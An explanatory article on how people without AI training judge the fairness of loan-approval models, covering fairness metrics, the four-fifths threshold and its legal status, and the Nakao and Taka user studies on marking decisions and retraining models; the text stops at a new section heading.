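# How people without AI training judge the fairness of a loan-approval model, and where their ideas of fairness conflict

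## What a loan model does and what "fair" can mean

Lay users are people with no training or professional experience in artificial intelligence. A small branch of research, mostly within human-computer interaction, examines how they judge whether a computer model grants and refuses loans fairly. Researchers show participants a model's decisions, or a choice of rules for making them, and record which ones the participants call fair. Most participants could also become decision subjects, the people a model makes decisions about, who in this case are loan applicants.

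A fairness notion is a person's own idea of what makes a decision fair. One example, which researchers call affordability, is that a loan should go to whoever can afford the repayments. A fairness metric is a formula that measures how far a model departs from one definition of fairness. Turning notions into metrics is hard, partly because it can be unclear what a person is objecting to. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* when they collected unfair marks, the labels participants use to flag particular loan decisions as unfair. Someone who marks a refusal may object to who lost out, to the way the model decided, or just to a prediction that looks wrong.

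### From application to decision

A loan model receives each application as a list of features, the facts the lender has recorded about the applicant, typically including income and years in the current job. The data that Taka and colleagues used also include car ownership, the day of the application and whether anyone accompanied the applicant. Some features, such as gender or age, are protected attributes, which are traits that discrimination law covers.

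A developer trains the model on past loans, each labeled repaid or not repaid. A training algorithm searches for a rule that predicts these labels from the features as closely as possible. Logistic regression, one of the simplest such rules, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. XGBoost, the method Taka and colleagues chose, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

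The model produces a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender then chooses a cut-off and approves applicants who score above it. Suppose it earns 100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 900 on one that fails. At repayment probability p, its expected profit is 100p − 900(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9, so it sets the cut-off there. If a failed loan starts to cost the lender less, for example because it now demands collateral, the cut-off drops, and some people it previously refused can get loans with the same score.

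Developers usually grade a model by its accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the labels. Accuracy can make a loan model look better than it is, because most borrowers repay. If 90 of 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everybody is right 90% of the time without distinguishing those who will repay from those who won't. Taka and colleagues compensated for this imbalance by leaving out part of the larger class of cases during training.

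### Why a "correct" decision is hard to check

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. It can therefore see when it mistakenly approved someone who defaulted, but not when it mistakenly refused someone who would have repaid.

The same gap distorts the training data. If a bank used to lend to women only when their records were spotless, the women in its files would repay more often than women applicants in general, and the files would not show whether the women it rejected would have repaid. Lenders can narrow the gap by granting loans to a random sample of applicants below the cut-off, which costs money. They can also guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid by looking at similar applicants who got loans, but this assumes that rejected and approved applicants behave alike, which is uncertain.

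Other data sets record the lender's decision instead of whether the borrower repaid. For instance, the reports that US mortgage lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act show whether the lender approved or denied each application, but not whether the borrower later repaid. A model trained on such records learns to reproduce the lender's past decisions, and its "errors" are predictions that differ from those decisions. If loan officers rejected creditworthy applicants because of their race, a model that repeats those rejections will be scored as accurate.

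Two public data sets recur in studies with lay users. German Credit holds 1,000 records with 20 features, including age and gender, and labels each person's credit as good or bad. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) used it for interviews because the task is simple enough for newcomers to follow. Home Credit is far larger. Taka and colleagues trained their first model on 70,000 of its records and kept 49 features, including gender, marital status and age. Its label marks clients who had difficulty with payments, and the researchers used that label as the basis for predicting whether to accept or reject an application.

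So the people whom the Home Credit label counts as rejections did get loans but struggled to repay them. In the first study by Taka and colleagues, the 1,000 applications that participants saw came from a part of the data whose labels the publishers had withheld for a competition, so even the researchers could not tell whether refusing a given application was a mistake.

### Outcome, procedural and interactional fairness

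Outcome fairness is fairness judged by who gets the loan. For example, someone who thinks it unfair that a bank approves 70% of married applicants and 45% of single ones is objecting to an outcome.

Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made, meaning which facts the model uses and whether the same rules apply to everyone. Suppose the weekday on which people apply slightly predicts repayment, so the model uses it. An applicant could find that absurd even if the prediction is right and every group gets the same share of loans. Under one procedural notion, called fairness through unawareness, a model is fair if it is never given certain attributes, such as gender.

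Interactional fairness is about how the lender treats people during the application. A bank may make a defensible decision by a defensible method and still treat the applicant badly, for example by sending a refusal with a reference number and no reason. Luo and colleagues describe interactional fairness as hard to measure because it depends on whether people understand the information they get and feel respected.

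A model can be fair in one of these three senses and unfair in another. A lender that deletes gender from its model has changed the procedure, but the gap in approvals between men and women may hardly change if they differ in income or years of employment. Research on AI has mostly dealt with outcomes because they are easy to quantify. There are few standard metrics for procedure, and studies of it tend to consider which features a model should be allowed to use.

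### The metrics

All the group metrics below use three approval rates for each group of applicants: *a* among all applicants, *r* among those who would repay, and *n* among those who would not.

The demographic parity ratio is the approval rate of the least approved group divided by that of the most approved group:

parity ratio = lowest *a* ÷ highest *a*

One measure of fairness is the ratio of two groups' approval rates, where 1 means equal rates. Some papers call this ratio disparate impact, and some fix in advance which group's rate is the numerator. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) divides the protected group's rate by the privileged group's. If a lender approves 50% of women and 40% of men, and women are the protected group, this gives 1.25, while dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.8. With several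 age bands, the lowest-over-highest version ignores every rate in between, so a band with a handful of applicants can determine the result. The ratio is convenient because it can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid.

Equal opportunity does need that knowledge. It holds when applicants who would repay are approved at the same rate in every group:

*r* in group A = *r* in group B

The equal opportunity difference is the gap between two groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay, and the ideal is 0. Nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, so any figure from real lending relies on the repayment records of people who got loans, or on guesses about those who didn't.

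The average odds difference widens the comparison to applicants who would not repay. It is the mean of two gaps:

average odds difference = ½ × ((*r* in A − *r* in B) + (*n* in A − *n* in B))

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in this score. Suppose the model approves group B's repayers 10 percentage points less often than A's and B's non-repayers 10 points more often. It makes mistakes more often for B in both cases, yet the score is 0. Some software therefore offers a version that averages the absolute sizes of the gaps. When each gap is 0, researchers say that equalized odds holds.

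Counterfactual fairness, in the simple version that these studies use, concerns one applicant at a time. Change only the applicant's protected attribute, leave every other feature alone, and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, the model passes for that person:

decision(features, gender = woman) = decision(features, gender = man)

A model without access to gender passes this test automatically, even if its other features correlate closely with gender. Fuller versions of the test also change the things that depend on gender, such as occupation or years in work, so they require a theory of what causes what.

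Consistency is a score for how often similar applicants get the same decision. For each applicant the analyst finds the *k* most similar others (Taka and colleagues used five), takes the share of them whom the model approved, and measures how far the applicant's own decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, lies from that share:

consistency = 1 − average of |own decision − share of the *k* nearest approved|

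An approved applicant with three approved neighbours out of five contributes a distance of 0.4. If every applicant had the same outcome as their neighbours, the score would be 1. Before calculating the score, someone has to decide what counts as "similar", and whether that includes two people with the same income but different ages is a question about fairness.

Researchers also use several related metrics. Predictive equality compares only *n* across groups. The outcome test, which is closely related to predictive parity, compares the share of approved applicants who repay. Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates among applicants who are alike on some legitimate feature, such as the amount they want to borrow. Conditional demographic disparity measures whether, among such comparable applicants, a group makes up a larger share of the refusals than of the approvals. The Theil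 index, originally a measure of income inequality, measures how unevenly a model spreads its benefits over individuals, with refused repayers getting the least and approved defaulters the most.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender can predict perfectly who will repay a loan. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay, and group B has 100, of whom 40 would. The lender approves only those 60 and 40 applicants. Equal opportunity holds because everyone who would repay gets a loan. The parity ratio, which is group B's approval rate divided by group A's, is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

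Now suppose the lender wants equal approval rates and grants 50 loans in each group, taking repayers first. The ratio of approval rates rises to 1. But only 50 of the 60 repayers in A (83%) get a loan, while all 40 repayers in B do, along with 10 people who will default. The table adds two more policies.

| Loans granted (A / B) | Parity ratio | Repayers approved (A / B) | Non-repayers approved (A / B) | Average odds difference (size) | Loans that fail |
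|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.67 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 83% / 100% | 0% / 17% | 0.17 | 10 |
| 60 / 60 | 1.00 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 33% | 0.17 | 20 |
| 50 / 40 | 0.80 | 83% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.08 | 0 |

Approving 60 loans in each group satisfies both parity and equal opportunity. But 20 of those loans fail, all in group B, while every comparable applicant in group A is refused. The policy therefore violates equalized odds and affordability.

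A little algebra shows why no cleverer policy escapes. If *p* is the share of a group who would repay, the group's approval rate is

*a* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

Suppose *r* and *n* are the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

*a* in A − *a* in B = (*p* in A − *p* in B) × (*r* − *n*)

The left side is zero, meaning the model satisfies parity, only if the groups repay at the same rate or *r* equals *n*. If *r* equals *n*, the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes it useless for lending. So when repayment rates differ, any model that distinguishes repayers from defaulters at all must give up parity or equalized odds.

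Giving each group 50 loans also violates individual fairness. The lender has to refuse ten people in A who would repay and accept ten in B who would not, so it must take group membership into account somewhere, for example through a lower cut-off for B. Some applicants would then get a different answer if only their group changed, so the model fails the counterfactual check. A single participant can reasonably believe that good payers deserve the same chance whatever their group, that groups should get loans at similar rates, and that the same rule should apply to everyone, but in this example those beliefs conflict.

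The example also leaves out why the 60 and the 40 differ. If B's applicants repay less often because earlier lenders charged them more or because they were kept out of better jobs, a participant may consider even a perfect predictor of repayment unfair.

### Where the 0.8 benchmark comes from

A fairness threshold is the largest departure from a metric's ideal value that a person will accept. A common threshold for the parity ratio is 0.8, which papers often present as the law. Nakao and colleagues write that under US law a ratio below 0.8 amounts to discrimination on a protected attribute. Luo and colleagues list a minimum of 80% among the legal mandates that AI experts align their thresholds with.

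The four-fifths figure comes from hiring and appears in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). When an employer selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, federal enforcement agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. Even when a test has an adverse impact, the employer can defend it by showing that it is valid for the job.

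The guidelines, which gave researchers their benchmark, do not cover age discrimination or list marital status among their groups. They therefore cover only one of the three protected attributes in the Home Credit data, gender. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists took one part of US discrimination law out of context and built it into popular fairness software as though it were the whole law.

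Lending has its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Federal Reserve's 1977 regulations under the act introduced an "effects test", which let people challenge neutral credit policies that had unequal effects, known as disparate impact. The regulations pointed to employment cases for guidance, and the sentence that introduced the test gave no ratio for deciding when effects were too unequal. In April 2026, the US consumer finance regulator published a new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026). Under the rule, the statute does not authorize liability for disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that question for credit, though it has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act. The rule took effect on 21 July. A law firm's guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*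 (Greenberg Traurig, 2026), left open whether courts would agree with it. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

The hiring guidelines are also at risk. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. The government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has sent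 the White House a proposal to withdraw them for review. The EEOC's published schedule, which the National Law Review described, projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

For a loan model, the 0.8 threshold is best read as a convention among researchers, and a lender can meet it in odd ways. In the example, the perfect predictor fails with a ratio of 0.67. If the lender refuses ten good payers in group A, the ratio rises to exactly 0.80, but group B gains nothing.

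### Why researchers began to ask lay users

AI experts have proposed 109 fairness metrics, by one count that Luo and colleagues cite, and more than 20 are in wide use. Luo and colleagues write that AI experts favour popular metrics that are easy to implement, often apply the same one to every protected attribute, and look mostly at the attributes listed in law. Nearly half of the studies that try to repair unfair models use a single metric. If metrics conflict as they do in the worked example, the choice of metric determines who gets loans, and applicants have no say in it.

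Fairness software used to be built for machine-learning specialists, and almost none of it suited the people affected by a decision. Nakao and colleagues therefore set out to build an interface that would let people with no technical or lending background find and correct unfair loan decisions. Taka and colleagues add that when an engineer automates a repair for one metric, it locks in a narrow definition of fairness. Asking the people affected might spare experts from choosing the metric and reveal concerns that the standard metrics miss, such as the use of income, which no discrimination law protects.

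Experts still play a part when lay users are asked what is fair. Most studies have kept the mathematics away from participants, and Luo and colleagues warn that this can introduce its own biases, because researchers then stand between people's preferences and what gets measured. Someone must also translate a complaint about a loan into a change in a model. When Taka and colleagues retrained their model on applications that participants had marked as unfair, they reversed the decision on each one, from refusal to approval or the other way round, so an objection to the procedure entered the training data as a corrected prediction.

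## Asking people to mark loan decisions as fair or unfair

People can mark a loan decision as unfair with one click. Studies that collect these marks differ mainly in whom they ask and what they show people first. Nakao and colleagues ran the largest study, with 388 people recruited online. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) then adapted the interface for 58 people with no background in AI, in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness*. That paper is the first version of *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*. The October 2024 revision presents the 58-person study as study 1 and adds a study 2 with 66 people, in which the model learned from the marks while participants were still working.

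| | Nakao and colleagues | Taka and colleagues, study 1 | Taka and colleagues, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 (journal version 2022) | 2023 | 2024 |
| Participants | 388 | 58 | 66 |
| Data | 1,000 decisions by an Italian bank | Home Credit | Home Credit |
| Decisions on screen | 300 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Possible marks | fair, unfair | fair, unfair | unfair only |
| Model learns during the session | no | no | yes |
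| Model's parity ratio at the start | nationality 0.72 | gender 0.76, marital status 0.65, age 0.46 | gender 0.85, marital status 0.71, age 0.68 |

Only study 1 was limited to lay users. More than half of the 388 people in the largest study had programmed, knew some AI or statistics, or both. The researchers in study 2 tried to recruit people without AI experience but did not exclude others.

### What a participant sees and does

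All three interfaces list applications with the model's decision on each and a percentage that the researchers call confidence. In the version by Nakao and colleagues, this percentage is the model's calculated probability of approval, and the model approves anything above 50%. A refusal at 8% is therefore firm, although a newcomer could easily read it as a refusal made with low confidence.

Clicking on a row opens the application, with a bar for each of the 26 features the model uses. The length of the bar shows the feature's weight. Its colour shows how much the feature contributed to this particular decision, blue for a push towards approval and red for a push towards refusal. The contribution is the weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature, and logistic regression turns the contributions into a confidence:

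s = constant + sum of (weight × value)

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s)

Participants can drag a bar to change the weight. Suppose an applicant's total, s, is 0.4, which gives a confidence of 60% and an approval. A participant thinks the model gives too much weight to the applicant's long history with the bank and shortens that bar, which lowers s by 0.6 to −0.2. The confidence falls to 45%, and the model would reject the applicant. The 388 participants did not see the effects of their new weights, because Nakao and colleagues calculated them after the sessions.

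To help participants judge a decision, a scatter plot places the other applications by their confidence and by their similarity to the one on screen. Clicking on a point shows the two applicants side by side. Nakao and colleagues calculated similarity as a plain average over all features, so a difference in gender counts as much as a difference in income. Not everyone would accept that definition of "similar". Participants then mark the decision as fair or unfair, and can flag it for a human to look at.

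Taka and colleagues kept most of this for study 1 and added a second tab showing the approval rate for each value of a feature, the parity ratio, and a diagram of which features influence which others. Their model, XGBoost, doesn't multiply an applicant's income by a single fixed number, so a weight can only describe how heavily the model relies on a feature overall.

In study 1 the screen tallied each person's marks, but the model and its predictions did not change, and the researchers conceded that one could describe participants as "flying blind". For study 2 they cut the list to 100 applications, removed the "fair" option and retrained the model as people went along. Once a participant had dealt with an application, it locked as either "Unfair" or "Checked". The predictions for the remaining applications then changed, along with the weights and a table of fairness metrics. Participants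 could undo their last response if they disliked its effect on the model.

### Four invented applicants

The interface grew out of workshops that Nakao and colleagues held with 12 people, three in the US, five in the UK and four in Japan. *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) reported that all of them had applied for a loan before and most had a bachelor's degree. Each national group met online twice, for two hours at a time.

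The first meeting began with people's own experiences of fair and unfair decisions, and with questions about AI in hiring and medicine. Then the researchers presented four fictitious loan applications. The AI approved a small loan for a used car for Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score. It refused Sadia Mohammed, who had a part-time job, a low income and a low credit score. It also refused Jennifer Clary, whose details closely resembled Mark Benson's, but approved Kwame Odejima, who looked like a riskier customer. The Japanese group discussed the same four cases under the names Kazufumi Takahashi, Chihe Pak, Maika Suzuki and Dũng Nguyên.

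The researchers included Jennifer Clary's case as one that would look plainly unfair, and Sadia Mohammed's partly to bring out any suspicion of bias based on age or against minorities. This gave the groups something to argue about, but it also meant the researchers had decided in advance where the unfairness lay.

People used several standards at once. They looked at income, loan amount and employment to see whether an applicant could afford the loan. They compared approval rates and asked for similar applicants who had received a different answer. They also worried about what they couldn't see, such as whether the model used gender, and cared strongly that the procedure was logical and used no protected or incorrect information. One British participant said that "unfair is being stereotyped" and gave the example of a postcode being taken as a sign that someone belongs to a certain community.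 Another didn't understand the credit score, one of the main facts on the form: "I don't really know what a credit score of 921 is." A third thought AI was too black and white and wanted a person to handle borderline cases.

The researchers turned these requests into clickable mock-ups, which the groups tried out three weeks later. Twelve people are enough to show that some borrowers hold a notion, but not how common it is. Stumpf and colleagues add that they had to shorten the activities because they were working online, and that discussion was hard to run over video.

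### What 388 people marked

For the online study, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo supplied 1,000 anonymized loan decisions. Nakao and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on 700 of them and showed participants its predictions for the other 300. The model was trained to predict the bank's decisions, not whether applicants repaid their loans. It did this only moderately well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on approvals and refusals) of 0.618, where guessing gives 0.5.

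The model also treated foreigners, meaning applicants whose nationality was not that of the bank's country, less favorably. The parity ratio for nationality fell from 0.854 in the bank's records to 0.718 in the model's decisions, below the usual 0.8 threshold. The researchers did not build this in, and the gap widened during ordinary training.

The researchers gave participants no specific instructions. They had 20 minutes to consider whether the system made fair decisions and to suggest improvements. The researchers then removed 155 people, more than a quarter of everyone who took part, because they had finished impossibly fast, had not used the interface or had left the questionnaires incomplete.

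The remaining 388 marked 27.8 decisions as fair and 6.8 as unfair on average. The standard deviations (29.2 and 7.9) are larger than the means, so a minority must have marked far more decisions than most people did. Those who marked a larger share as unfair tended to give the whole system a lower fairness rating at the end, but the correlation was weak (−0.22) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ratings.

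When the researchers asked people how they had judged fairness, 26% mentioned affordability, 16% equality of opportunity and 15% individual fairness, so over 40% mentioned none of these. How often people mention affordability may depend on how they are asked, since only 4 of the 30 people Luo and colleagues later interviewed reasoned that way.

The researchers chose the names of these categories. They used "equality of opportunity" to describe people who checked how the model treated applicants of different ages, genders or nationalities, not to refer to the equal opportunity metric. The individual fairness category seems to include people who looked at an applicant's credit risk, years with the bank and loan insurance, though much of that could just as well count as affordability. People also spent time on the purpose and type of the loan, which don't clearly belong to any of the three categories.

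### Where the unfair marks fell

Nakao and colleagues calculated what share of the marks on each application were "unfair". This share averaged 0.243 for foreigners, about one and a half times the average of 0.159 for citizens. The researchers concluded that participants seemed able to find the problem with nationality.

Participants may have noticed the effects of the model's bias without finding its cause. Many wrote that they saw no systematic errors. The share of unfair marks also rose with the attention people paid to an application's credit risk (a correlation of 0.65). Foreigners in the data may have differed from citizens in credit risk or in how long they had been customers, and the comparison between the two groups does not hold those features constant.

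Of the 2,637 unfair marks, 57.6% went to approved citizens, 20.1% to refused citizens, 7.9% to approved foreigners and 14.4% to refused foreigners. Nakao and colleagues read this as evidence that people overwhelmingly focused on approved applications. That would be surprising, since one might expect people to object mostly to refusals.

But the percentages mean little without the number of applications in each group, which the researchers did not report. If most of the 300 applicants were citizens and the model approved most of them, approved citizens would receive most of the "unfair" marks even if participants marked at random. The table applies the real marks to two invented sets of 300 applications, each with 240 citizens and 60 foreigners. In both sets, the ratio of approval rates is close to the model's 0.718.

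| | Approved citizens | Refused citizens | Approved foreigners | Refused foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair marks (approximate number) | 1,519 | 530 | 208 | 380 |
| Set A: applications | 180 | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| Set A: unfair marks per application | 8.4 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Set B: applications | 120 | 120 | 22 | 38 |
| Set B: unfair marks per application | 12.7 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

In set A, refused foreigners receive by far the most objections per application, and citizens receive almost the same number whether they are approved or refused. This is the pattern to expect if people noticed the bias. In set B, approved citizens receive the most objections per application, and refused citizens receive few. The published percentages are consistent with either pattern.

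Even the missing counts would not settle the question, because participants chose which applications to open. When they sorted the list, they mostly used confidence or the model's decision, and either order can put a block of approvals at the top. Dividing unfair marks by all marks, separately for each of the four groups, would solve both problems, but the researchers calculated that ratio only for foreigners overall and citizens overall. If approved citizens did attract the most objections, it would still be unclear whether participants thought those citizens did not deserve the loans or thought foreigners should have got them too.

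### Scores for countries, applied to people

Nakao and colleagues also looked for cultural differences, using Geert Hofstede's six scales for scoring countries. Hofstede began developing the scales in the 1970s from research on IBM employees around the world. Uncertainty avoidance, for example, concerns how well a society tolerates ambiguity, and indulgence concerns how freely it lets people enjoy themselves. The researchers assigned each participant their country's scores, usually those of the country they lived in, and split the participants into a high and a low group on each scale.

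People from countries with high uncertainty avoidance marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for people from countries with low uncertainty avoidance. People from countries with low indulgence marked 7.4 as unfair, compared with 5.5 for those from countries with high indulgence. People from countries that score high on "masculinity", Hofstede's term for assertive and competitive societies, marked fewer decisions as fair.

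This is weak evidence about culture. Hofstede himself warned against deriving scores for individuals, and giving everyone their country's score ignores differences among its people. Of the 388 participants, 345 came from Europe and two from Asia, so the study mostly compares European countries, which also differ in banking, immigration and much else. The groups also overlap. Portugal scores high on uncertainty avoidance and low on indulgence, while Sweden shows the opposite pattern, so two apparent findings could come from the same people. Nakao and colleagues give these two countries as an example and say they lack the data to confirm a difference.

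Some figures are also hard to reconcile. In high-masculinity countries, 34% of participants mentioned affordability, compared with 26% in low-masculinity ones. These can't average to the 26% given for the whole sample unless the researchers used different denominators.

### Cars, jobs and gender

An unfair mark doesn't include a reason, but the weights people changed hint at one. In study 1, 49 of the 58 participants adjusted weights as well as marking decisions, most often the weight for car ownership. The first version of the paper reports that 34 people adjusted that weight in at least one application and 23 adjusted the weight for gender. The revised version reports 39 and 28.

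On average, participants in study 1 lowered the weights on car ownership, gender and education. They raised the weights on occupation, housing and years in employment, and gave some weight to income, which the model had left at zero. Many apparently thought that a lender should look at a person's job and earnings, not at whether they have a car. But they also raised the weights on marital status and age, which are protected attributes, and this doesn't fit the idea that they were trying to remove discrimination as the law defines it. The averages are crude, though, because when a weight starts out small, a modest movement of the slider changes it by several hundred percent.

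In study 2, 44 of the 66 participants reweighted age, more than any other attribute. Income was reweighted by 39, years in the current job by 33, and car ownership, loan amount and type of income by 28 each. Gender was reweighted by 26 and marital status by 23. The average change to age was only −1.5%. Participants may have changed it in opposite directions or made only small adjustments.

People chose different attributes when they filtered the list. Eighteen filtered by age, 11 by gender, 7 by income, and 6 each by marital status and whether someone had accompanied the applicant. The pattern in study 1 was almost the same. The minority who used filters seem to have done so mostly to compare groups, and people probably turned to finances when they thought about what the model should consider.

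Taka and colleagues infer that many participants weren't thinking in terms of the usual metrics. They write in their discussion that fewer than half interacted with the protected attributes. That is true of each protected attribute in study 1, but two thirds of participants in study 2 changed the weight on age.

The screen may explain some of this. In study 2 it displayed metrics for gender, marital status and age by default. People could add others, but hardly anyone did. At most three people added any given feature, and only two people removed one of the three defaults, so most participants kept the researchers' initial list of things to check.

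### The same treatment for everyone

Before study 2 began, Taka and colleagues asked participants to choose from a list of ways to judge fairness in a loan application. Of the 66 participants, 31 said lenders should treat people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Another 25 said lenders should not disproportionately disadvantage legally protected groups, a view that corresponds to group metrics such as the parity ratio. Only 9 said lenders should treat similar people the same.

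The researchers matched the most popular answer to counterfactual fairness, under which a decision should stay the same if only the protected attribute changes. The match is loose because someone who believes that only ability to repay should count would agree that everyone deserves the same treatment, and so would someone who wants the lender to delete gender from its data. People may also have chosen the answer because it sounded the most decent.

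Those 31 people also could not check their preferred notion on screen. Taka and colleagues displayed the parity ratio and the average odds difference because these had responded best to the marks in study 1, and they calculated a counterfactual metric only after seeing the questionnaire answers. By that metric, the model was already fairly good at the start, scoring between 0.85 and 0.92 for the three protected attributes, where 1 is ideal. Participants who wanted equal treatment therefore had few violations to find, and the display did not directly help them find any.

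### Twenty minutes and intuition

Judging loan decisions this way is tiring. In study 2, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Average scores were high for mental demand (17.2), effort (17.0) and time pressure (14.3), and lower for physical demand (7.2). Participants described the interface as complex or at times confusing in 21 comments, complained of too much information and too little time in 17, and praised the interface as simple and clear in another 11. Nakao and colleagues also found relatively high mental demand and effort, although most of their participants said there was nothing else they wanted to see or do.

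The time limit looks tight. Participants in the study by Nakao and colleagues marked an average of about 35 decisions in 20 minutes, or one every 35 seconds, while also exploring the charts and comparing applicants. That is too fast to weigh 26 features, so people presumably looked at two or three facts that mattered to them.

Participants in study 2 most often reported using bar charts that showed the share of each group the model approved, with 39 responses. The parity ratio had 36 responses, looking through applications and judging intuitively had 35, the average odds difference had 29, and sorting or filtering the list for patterns had 27. The popularity of the bar charts is not surprising, because they contain the same information as the parity ratio and are less intimidating. The number who went by intuition makes it harder to treat each mark as a considered view, but people who feel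 that a refusal is unfair in real life don't usually consult a metric either.

A short session also affects which decisions get marked. On average, the 388 participants left almost nine out of ten decisions unmarked, and a missing mark could mean that a decision seemed fine or that the person never reached it. Taka and colleagues showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people marked the same ones and sometimes contradicted each other. Shuffling the list would have spread the marks over more applications. The researchers recommend allowing at least an hour and warn that adding explanations to help people could overload them further.

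## Retraining the model on people's marks

Taka and colleagues turned participants' marks into training data for a loan model by flipping the label of each decision marked as unfair. They added an application to the training set as an approval if a participant marked its refusal as unfair, and as a refusal if a participant marked its approval as unfair. Then they retrained the model on the enlarged set.

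Flipping a label can distort what the participant meant. Someone might mark a citizen's approval as unfair because the model refused similar foreigners, and flipping that label would train the model to refuse the citizen too. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, more than half of the unfair marks were on approved citizens. They did not flip labels, but if they had, the gap in approval rates between citizens and foreigners might have narrowed mainly because fewer citizens got loans.

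Taka and colleagues tried three recipes on the marks from study 1:

- **All marks.** They flipped the labels of applications marked unfair and added those marked fair with the label unchanged.
- **Unfair marks only.** They ignored the fair marks, reasoning that people may find problem cases easier to identify.
- **Marks and weights.** They used only the applications for which a participant had both given a mark and changed feature weights, and passed the weights to the training algorithm.

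The applications shown in study 1 had no recorded outcome, so the only label available to add to the training data was the model's own prediction. A fair mark therefore trains the model on its own decision as if that decision were a fact about the applicant.

How much a single mark counts depends on how Taka and colleagues weighted the training records. They adjusted the weight of every record to "equalize the contribution" of the marks and the older records. This could mean that the marks together weigh as much as the older records together, so with 10 marks and 10,000 older records, each mark would count as much as 1,000 older records. It could also mean that every record counts the same, in which case 10 marks would have little effect. The measurements from study 1 jumped about as the researchers added marks one by one, which fits the first reading better, although retraining alone can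 also cause jumps.

### One model for everyone, or one each

Taka and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the marks. For the global model, they added everyone's marks at once and retrained once, as a company might do with feedback from a crowd. For the personal models, they gave each participant a separate copy and added that person's marks one at a time in the order they were made, retraining after each. In study 1 they trained both kinds after the sessions. In study 2 they trained the personal models while people worked and built the global model later.

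A global model settles disagreements by something like a vote. Suppose ten people open the same refused application, six mark it unfair and four mark it fair. The training set gains six copies labeled "approve" and four labeled "refuse". If nothing else in the data resembled this applicant, the algorithm would choose the approval probability *p* that minimizes its usual penalty for wrong predictions:

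penalty = −6 log(*p*) − 4 log(1 − *p*)

The minimum is at *p* = 0.6, so the model approves the loan. When the researchers use only the unfair marks, they drop the four fair marks, which were the only ones keeping *p* from rising. The same would happen if only one person in ten had objected, so dropping the fair marks gives more influence to people who object.

Personal models avoid the vote but are based on very little data. One participant in study 1 supplied only six marks. To smooth out jumps in the metrics, Taka and colleagues averaged each metric over all the steps, so the personal results from study 1 are averages rather than scores for the final models. For example, if the parity ratio after each of a person's three marks was 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80, that person's result is 0.76, although their final model scores 0.80.

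### What XGBoost does with people's weights

Nakao and colleagues based their interface on explanatory debugging, in which a system explains its decisions and people correct it. One principle of this approach is that the system should act on the corrections. This is straightforward with logistic regression because each weight is a number in the formula. If a participant halves the weight on income, income counts half as much.

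XGBoost has no such number to change. Taka and colleagues instead passed the participants' weights to a setting called feature_weights. According to XGBoost's documentation, this setting determines how likely the algorithm is to select each feature when it uses column sampling, which means considering only a random subset of the features when building a tree or a branch. By default the algorithm considers all the features, so the setting has no effect.

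XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* has ten features and randomly samples two of them at each branch. With equal weights, income would be one of the two candidates 20% of the time. If a participant doubled its weight, that would rise to about 35%. The algorithm can't use income at the other branches, and even when income is a candidate, the algorithm picks whichever of the two better separates repayers from defaulters. The weight also has no direction, so a participant can't use it to make a long career count in an applicant's favour.

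This has confused programmers too. In a thread on XGBoost's forum, *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, a user set a feature's weight to zero and still found the feature in the finished trees. Another user replied that the weights set sampling probabilities, so they matter only when sampling is on, and that decision trees have no coefficient to set.

Taka and colleagues do not report their sampling setting. In study 2, the global model trained with weights was very different from the one trained without them, which suggests that sampling was on. Participants saw a slider for each feature's importance, but the researchers used its position as the chance of drawing that feature. They also rescaled the weights to add up to 1 after each change, so raising one weight lowered all the others. The results with weights are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a lender followed people's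 wishes about what should count.

### Averaged weights at the Italian bank

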